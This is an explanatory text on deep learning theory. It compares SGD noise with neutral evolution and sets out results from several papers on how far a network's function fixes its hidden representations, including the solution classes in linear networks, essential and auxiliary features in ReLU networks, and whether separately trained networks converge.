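Neutral evolution and network training differ most in their source of randomness. A mutation can occur at any position in a gene, whether or not it affects fitness. Gradient noise, by contrast, has no component along a continuous symmetry of the loss, and it vanishes entirely once the network fits every example exactly.

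Minibatch noise is arguably more like an environment that changes every generation than like neutral drift. Each minibatch favours slightly different weights, as dry and wet years favour different plants. These fluctuations do not select for or against a change that makes no difference in any environment, so a counterpart of neutral drift in network training would need a source of variation that does not depend on the loss.

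Independent noise provides one. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) make the connection exact in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their algorithm adds an independent Gaussian change with standard deviation σ to every weight. It always keeps a change that does not raise the loss, and keeps one that raises it by ΔL with probability exp(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the selection is. For small changes, the weights θ follow

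dθ/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇L + white noise

where the noise has variance σ² per step in every weight. In other words, mutation and selection together act like gradient descent with injected noise, and the result needs no population.

Along an exactly flat direction the gradient term is zero, so the weights follow an ordinary random walk. With σ = 0.001, they typically move about 0.1 along such a direction in 10,000 steps. This is why artificial noise spread the weights along the valley in the two-weight model.

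Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that hidden representations in linear networks rotate randomly under SGD. This rotation is closer to neutral drift, although the diffusion arises only indirectly.

### Robustness without a population

SGD can favour robust solutions even though it has no population. In the two-weight model, small independent random changes of typical size s to both weights raise the loss by about s²(u² + w²) on average. The average increase is about 4.25s² at (2, ½) and 2s² at (1, 1). SGD approaches the balance point (1, 1), which is also the most robust point on its branch.

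SGD works differently from evolution in a large population, where fragile genotypes lose more offspring and the survivors shift the average. It also differs from evolution in a single lineage, where a harmful mutation fails and the lineage stays where it was. SGD moves the weights a little on every step, and persistent noise can push them towards the wider parts of a valley, although in some of Ziyin and colleagues' linear networks it led to sharper solutions.

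Independent noise can also favour wide valleys, for a simpler reason. A small population spends equal time at every neutral genotype, and weights moved by independent noise similarly spend equal time in equal volumes of the low-loss region. If the curvature across one part of a valley is a quarter as large as elsewhere, the low-loss region there is twice as wide, so the weights spend about twice as long there. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* describes a similar effect in which genetic drift pushes populations towards phenotypes that more genotypes produce, while selection pushes them towards fitter ones.

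### Does neutral movement help find improvements?

In evolution, neutral movement can help a population find improvements because it changes which mutants are within reach. Two RNA sequences with the same shape can have neighbours with quite different shapes. Aguirre and colleagues describe simulations in which RNA populations stay at one shape for a long time while accumulating neutral mutations, then switch quickly when one mutant finds a fitter shape. Similarly, the genetic diversity of influenza A grows before a new strain that evades immunity takes over.

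*Environment-dependent epistasis increases phenotypic diversity in gene regulatory networks* reports experiments on synthetic gene circuits in which diversity that had no effect on the original phenotype helped produce new phenotypes after further mutation or recombination. Robustness can also help because, as Bloom and colleagues point out, a more stable protein can tolerate useful mutations that would otherwise make it unfold.

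Neutral movement can also trap a population. In many neutral networks, robust genotypes mostly neighbour other robust genotypes. The longer a population stays on such a network, the less likely it becomes to leave, because fewer of its mutations change the phenotype.

Neural networks probably need neutral drift less than evolving populations do to find improvements. A population finds a possible improvement only when a mutant happens to have it, whereas the gradient gives the slope of the loss in every direction at once. Movement along a symmetry orbit also cannot improve performance by itself.

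Movement along a flat direction can still affect later learning. Suppose the best value of the product uw in the two-weight model changes from 1 to 2. Gradient descent changes the product at a rate proportional to u² + w², so learning starts about twice as fast from (2, ½) as from (1, 1), although both settings compute the same function. Under Adam, the starting point can even affect the final function, as it did in Singh's transformers.

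A spare neuron is a closer parallel to neutral exploration. When a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep the original role while the other changes freely and may acquire a new role. A neuron's incoming weights can also change freely while its outgoing weight is zero. Independent noise would make them drift until the neuron detected something useful, and the gradient could then increase the outgoing weight. SGD alone would not produce this drift, because the incoming weights get no gradient while the outgoing weight is zero.

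The evidence from trained networks mostly concerns directed movement. Label noise moved Damian and colleagues' image classifier to solutions with better test accuracy, and weight decay moved Musat's networks from memorisation to a general rule. Neither result shows that random drift along flat directions helps. In Kucharavy and colleagues' experiments, networks at flatter minima had a head start because they performed better on the digits they already knew, but they did not learn the two missing digits any faster.

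## Which internal features does the loss fix, and which does it leave open?

The loss fixes the features that a network's function depends on, but not how strongly its neurons express them or what else the neurons respond to. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have very different hidden activity. Weight decay and gradient noise can remove much of this freedom, and separately trained networks often end up with similar hidden activity. Other features, including which neuron plays which role, depend largely on the starting weights.

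### Four classes of solution in a linear network

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) described every solution of a two-layer linear network with hidden representation W₁x and output W₂W₁x. They divided input directions into three groups. Relevant directions affect the correct output, irrelevant directions vary in the training data but don't affect the correct output, and unobserved directions never occur in the training data. They defined four classes of solution, according to what each minimises besides the loss.

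| Class | What it also minimises | Does the training data determine the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Squared size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Squared hidden activity plus squared outgoing weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Squared weights of both layers | Yes |

The similarity matrix contains the inner products between hidden responses, which rotation doesn't change, so the hidden activity can rotate freely even in the last two classes.

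Every solution belongs to the general class, and every minimum-weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution. A minimum-representation-norm solution need not be a least-squares solution, because it can respond to unobserved inputs in ways that a least-squares solution can't. The two minimum-norm classes coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and each have variance 1.

A small example shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose a network has to output x₁ and ignore x₂. One hidden neuron computes x₁ and has an outgoing weight of 1. Another computes kx₂ and has an outgoing weight of 0. The output is x₁ for any k. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce the hidden responses (1, k) and (1, −k), whose cosine similarity is

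(1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

This is 1 at k = 0, 0 at k = 1 and −0.98 at k = 10, so two inputs that need the same output can have identical, unrelated or almost opposite hidden responses. Minimising either norm makes k zero.

Braun and colleagues gave a more extreme example. A network learned where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of living things and objects, and they found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden responses, plotted together, formed the shape of an elephant. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar responses. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the similarities also reflected the inputs that happened to encode the items.

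In the two-weight model, the hidden activity depends on the input's units if we minimise the weight norm, but not if we minimise the representation norm. The hidden activity is wx and the output is uwx. If the only training example is x = 2, y = 2, the smallest weights that fit it are u = w = 1, which give a hidden activity of 2. Minimising the representation norm instead makes the hidden activity equal to the outgoing weight u, so both are √2, or about 1.41. If we record the same input in different units, as x = 1, the smallest weights become u = w = √2 and the hidden activity falls to 1.41, while minimising the representation norm still gives 1.41.

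### A random walk that breaks a decoder

Braun and colleagues also simulated movement through these solutions. Their network had 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, and learned 4 random examples. For general solutions, each step changed both weight matrices at random, and then gradient descent returned them to the solution manifold. For the minimum-norm classes, each step rotated the hidden activity at random.

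A linear decoder was fitted before the walk to read the correct outputs from the hidden activity. Its error rose quickly during the walk because its weights stayed fixed while the hidden activity changed, and even a rotation of that activity was enough to make it fail. The network's own outputs stayed correct because its outgoing weights changed to match the new hidden activity. The similarity matrix was more informative, since it stayed constant in the minimum-norm classes and fluctuated unpredictably in the least-squares class.

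The simulation imposed this movement, so it doesn't show that SGD would produce it.

Researchers often compare networks by using linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's. Braun and colleagues found that the accuracy of these predictions depended more on the class of each solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. In the example above, the activity of a network with k = 1 perfectly predicts that of a network with k = 0, but the reverse prediction fails because the k = 0 network does not represent x₂.

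### Why robustness to weight noise matters

The network outputs x₁ for every input whatever k is, so its performance on new inputs doesn't depend on k. Its robustness to input noise doesn't depend on k either, because an error in x₁ changes the output by the same amount for every k, and an error in x₂ doesn't change it at all. Braun and colleagues proved that in any two-layer linear network, the expected loss under input noise depends on the weights only through the overall map W₂W₁. Input noise therefore selects least-squares solutions, whose similarity matrices can still vary.

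Weight noise does depend on the hidden activity. If each outgoing weight has a random error with variance s², the mean squared error for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises by

s²(1 + k²)

which is s² at k = 0 and 101s² at k = 10. The output normally ignores the second neuron, but an error in its outgoing weight lets its activity through. Errors in the incoming weights matter more when the outgoing weights are large. With a suitable ratio between the noise in the two layers, the expected loss is a constant plus

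(|W₁X|² + |W₂|²) / 2P

where X contains the P training inputs. This is smallest for the minimum-representation-norm solutions. Other ratios only multiply the similarity matrix by a constant, so robustness to weight noise selects representations that reflect the task.

This is a reason such representations might be useful, but it doesn't explain how they arise. The analysis assumes no particular learning algorithm, and ordinary training does not directly reward robustness to weight noise. However, weight decay favours small weights, which also leads to a task-specific similarity matrix.

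### Tests on MNIST

Braun and colleagues then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They changed its weights until the hidden responses to 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. This condition is looser than preserving the function, because the network's confidence in each label could change.

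For a stricter test, they trained eight networks from different random starts and altered each network in four ways. Three alterations leave the network's output unchanged on every input. The fourth changes the incoming weights along input directions that the training data never covers, such as pixels that are blank in every training image, so it leaves the output unchanged only on the training data.

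| Alteration | With noisy inputs | With noisy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling neurons | No extra error | Error rises faster |
| Adding neurons with zero outgoing weight | No extra error | Error rises faster |
| Duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights | No extra error | Error rises faster, but the copies partly average out the noise |
| Changing weights in unobserved directions | Error rises faster | No extra error |

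When there was almost no noise, none of the alterations raised the test error. The results match the linear theory and show that we can infer little from normal test accuracy about how a network organises its hidden activity. But the researchers made these alterations after training, so the tests don't show how much of this variety comes from training itself.

### Essential and auxiliary features

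In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They examined how each known parameter symmetry changes the hidden activity. They use "feature" to mean one neuron's pattern of responses across a set of inputs. Apart from reordering neurons, every symmetry they considered consists of adding, duplicating or scaling features, or reversing one of these operations.

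In a ReLU network, each neuron has a boundary in input space where it switches on, and this creates a kink in its response. Several neurons can share a boundary. For each boundary, Theiss and colleagues computed

β = Σ |wᵢ| aᵢ

where the sum runs over the neurons that share the boundary, |wᵢ| is the length of neuron i's incoming weights including its bias, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. If β is zero, the kinks cancel and the output is smooth there. If it isn't, the boundary is essential, and every network on the same symmetry orbit must have at least one neuron with that boundary. The orbit here includes networks of different widths.

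The neurons at essential boundaries provide the essential features, and all others provide auxiliary features. The similarity matrix is the sum of their contributions:

Σ γᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σ δⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ

where each fᵢ lists an essential feature's responses to the inputs and each uⱼ an auxiliary one's. Rescaling neurons can give γᵢ and δⱼ any positive values, so the function determines which boundaries must be present but not how much each contributes to the similarities.

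ReLU networks that compute the same function share a neuron's boundary but may not share its exact feature, because the neuron can respond on either side of the boundary. Tanh networks that compute the same function all contain the features of the smallest such network, though each feature's scale and sign may differ.

### Two networks that solve XOR

The XOR task is to decide whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, have opposite signs. Two of the solutions that Theiss and colleagues found have simple forms after rescaling:

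- Network A computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 1.
- Network B computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1.

Networks A and B both output 1 when their two inputs have opposite signs and −1 when the signs are the same. But they compute different functions, because at (0, 0) Network A outputs −1 and Network B outputs 1.

We can add a neuron to Network A that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2). Its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output for any input. The table gives the hidden responses.

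| Input | Network A | Network A with spare neuron | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, −1) | 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 4, 2 |

In Network A, the inner product between the responses to any two different inputs is zero. In Network B, it is 4 between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), 8 between either of these and (1, 1), and zero for the remaining pairs. Adding the spare neuron to Network A doesn't change its function, but gives it the same inner products between different inputs as Network B, which computes a different function.

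Training produces both kinds of solution. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron networks on XOR with Adam. The loss fell almost to zero in 296 of them, which learned six types of solution. Three types (140 networks) use the difference x₁ − x₂, as Network A does, and the other three (156 networks) use the sum, as Network B does. Every training step used all four examples, so there was no gradient noise, and only the starting weights determined which type a network learned.

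### Wider networks have more freedom

Theiss and colleagues compared a ReLU network's similarity matrix with a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings, and calculated the highest and lowest correlations possible without changing the network's function. They proved that this range widens as neurons are added. It eventually reaches a limit that is the same for every function.

If there are P test inputs and each has at least P − 1 components, as is usual for images, the correlation with any reference can typically come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. To have this full range, a network needs at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum required to compute its function, which is 44 extra neurons for 10 images and 4,949 for 100. A high correlation with brain activity therefore isn't enough to show that a network computes what the brain does, though it may still be useful evidence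 if training makes high correlations unlikely in networks that compute something else.

### When minimum norm restores a unique geometry

Choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function can remove this freedom. Auxiliary neurons add to the sum of squared weights without contributing to the function, so the smallest solution has none. In that solution, each remaining neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal norm. Each essential boundary then contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to the size of its β, which also measures how much the boundary contributes to the function.

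In Network A with the spare neuron, the squared weights sum to 12, not counting the constant −1 in the output. Removing the spare neuron reduces the sum to 6, and balancing the other two neurons reduces it further, to about 5.66. Theiss and colleagues proved that each of the six types of XOR solution has a unique minimum-weight similarity matrix, which stays the same however many neurons we add.

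This result doesn't hold for every function. The tent function max(0, 1 − |x|) has kinks at −1, 0 and 1, so a ReLU network needs three neurons to compute it. Either all three are active to the right of their kinks or all three are active to the left, and the minimum weight norm is the same either way. At x = 2, where the output is zero, all three neurons are active in the first version and none are in the second. A network with six or more neurons can combine the two versions in any proportion, so its similarity matrix can vary continuously while the weight norm stays at its minimum.

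The ReLU autoencoders described earlier, whose similarity matrix kept drifting despite weight decay, are another exception. The kinks of each pair of opposite neurons cancel, so the network has no essential boundaries and the minimum-norm theorem doesn't apply. According to Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, random noise in the neurons' responses would not generally favour one angle over another. A task that gave some input directions special importance would favour some angles over others.

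Theiss and colleagues do not claim to have covered every way of changing a network without changing its function, and their theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer. The minimum-norm results compare networks that compute exactly the same function. In practice, weight decay can also change the function, because it shrinks the weights even when doing so slightly raises the loss.

### Why do separately trained networks often agree?

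Separately trained networks often develop similar hidden representations, even though the function a network computes leaves so much of its internal structure open. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as networks become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

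How much networks converge depends on the measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even when the actual similarity does not. When they compared each score with what chance would produce, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks that process different kinds of data still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

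*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds more evidence of convergence. After a similar correction, vision and language models still represented relations between items similarly, both locally and across the whole dataset, and this similarity generally increased with capability. It was much weaker under measures that required distances to match more closely. The two papers reach different conclusions about overall structure, but neither finds strong convergence in exact distances.

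A similarity measure can also be so loose that networks agree almost automatically. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that some measures treat two representations as equivalent if any invertible linear transformation maps one to the other. If each network has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, and its responses to those inputs are linearly independent, any two such networks count as equivalent under these measures. The paper adds that networks that agree on one set of inputs may differ on others.

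*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two possible explanations for the convergence that remains. One is task difficulty, since fewer representations can support many tasks at once than can support one. The other is a shared training bias, since SGD tends to find simple representations that generalise well.

Theiss and colleagues reply that task difficulty alone doesn't explain why networks would learn similar representations. A harder task may allow fewer functions, but a network can still implement each one in many ways, and a larger network has more ways to do it. Developers usually make models larger as tasks get harder, so the range of possible representations need not shrink. This is a strong objection to difficulty as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that trained networks differ as much as they could, since training may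 still favor similar implementations.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025) give an example of such a bias in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They show that when two deep linear networks embedded in larger models are trained with SGD, every pair of layers learns the same representation up to a rotation, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee this agreement, since most solutions with the lowest loss lack it. SGD produces it because of the entropic loss described earlier.

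The original theorem, from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), assumes a very small learning rate and no weight decay. The paper also proves that weight decay generally destroys the agreement between networks. This is consistent with the minimum-norm results, which concern networks that receive the same inputs. In the earlier example with a change of units, the minimum-weight solution had a different hidden activity for each way of recording the same input. Weight decay can therefore give each network a unique geometry while making networks with differently encoded inputs disagree.

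Large models usually train with Adam and weight decay, so this theorem doesn't directly explain why their representations converge. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the agreement can fail. Still, the result shows that a shared training method can produce similar representations when the task alone would not.

### Held in place or merely frozen?

A feature that has stopped changing may be held in place, so that training would restore it after a small disturbance. It may instead be frozen, with nothing to restore it, because the gradients vanished or the learning rate reached zero. Researchers can't tell which from the final weights alone, but they can change the feature without changing the network's function, then resume training to see whether it returns. When Zhang, Reid and colleagues rescaled an MNIST network this way, SGD brought the curvature back down, so something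 in training was holding it low.

Plain SGD with squared error would not change the weights of the spare neuron in Network A, because the network fits all four examples exactly. Weight decay would shrink the neuron's incoming weights.

The table applies this distinction to the main features of a trained network.

| Feature | What fixes it | Main evidence | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential features | The function | Theiss and colleagues' theorem for one hidden layer | Held in place by the loss |
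| Balance between layers | Gradient noise and weight decay, or the starting weights if neither acts | Precise tests in linear networks, rougher ones in small nonlinear networks | Held while noise or weight decay persists, otherwise frozen |
| Weight norms before normalisation | Weight decay together with the growth that each step causes | Image classifiers and language models | Held with weight decay, still growing without it |
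| Similarities between hidden responses | Minimum norm in many cases, but not the function alone | Theorems by Braun and colleagues and Theiss and colleagues, with known exceptions | Stable in some small networks, drifting in others |
| Choice of basis, meaning the rotation of the hidden activity | Usually nothing in linear networks, but the activation function rules out most rotations in nonlinear layers | Random rotation of linear networks during SGD | Drifting while noise persists, otherwise frozen |
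| Which neuron has which role | Starting weights and early training noise | Image classifiers copied at different points in training | Usually held by loss barriers, but roles can move in language models |
| Surplus neurons | Starting weights, unless noise merges them or weight decay shrinks them | Clusters of near-identical neurons in image classifiers | Exact duplicates stay identical, while others may be frozen or still changing |

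These entries are for SGD. As described earlier, Adam differs on the balance between layers and the choice of basis.

A feature that training holds in place may have arisen by chance. In the earlier two-neuron network for |x|, the starting weights determine which neuron takes which role, and the loss barrier then makes both arrangements equally stable.
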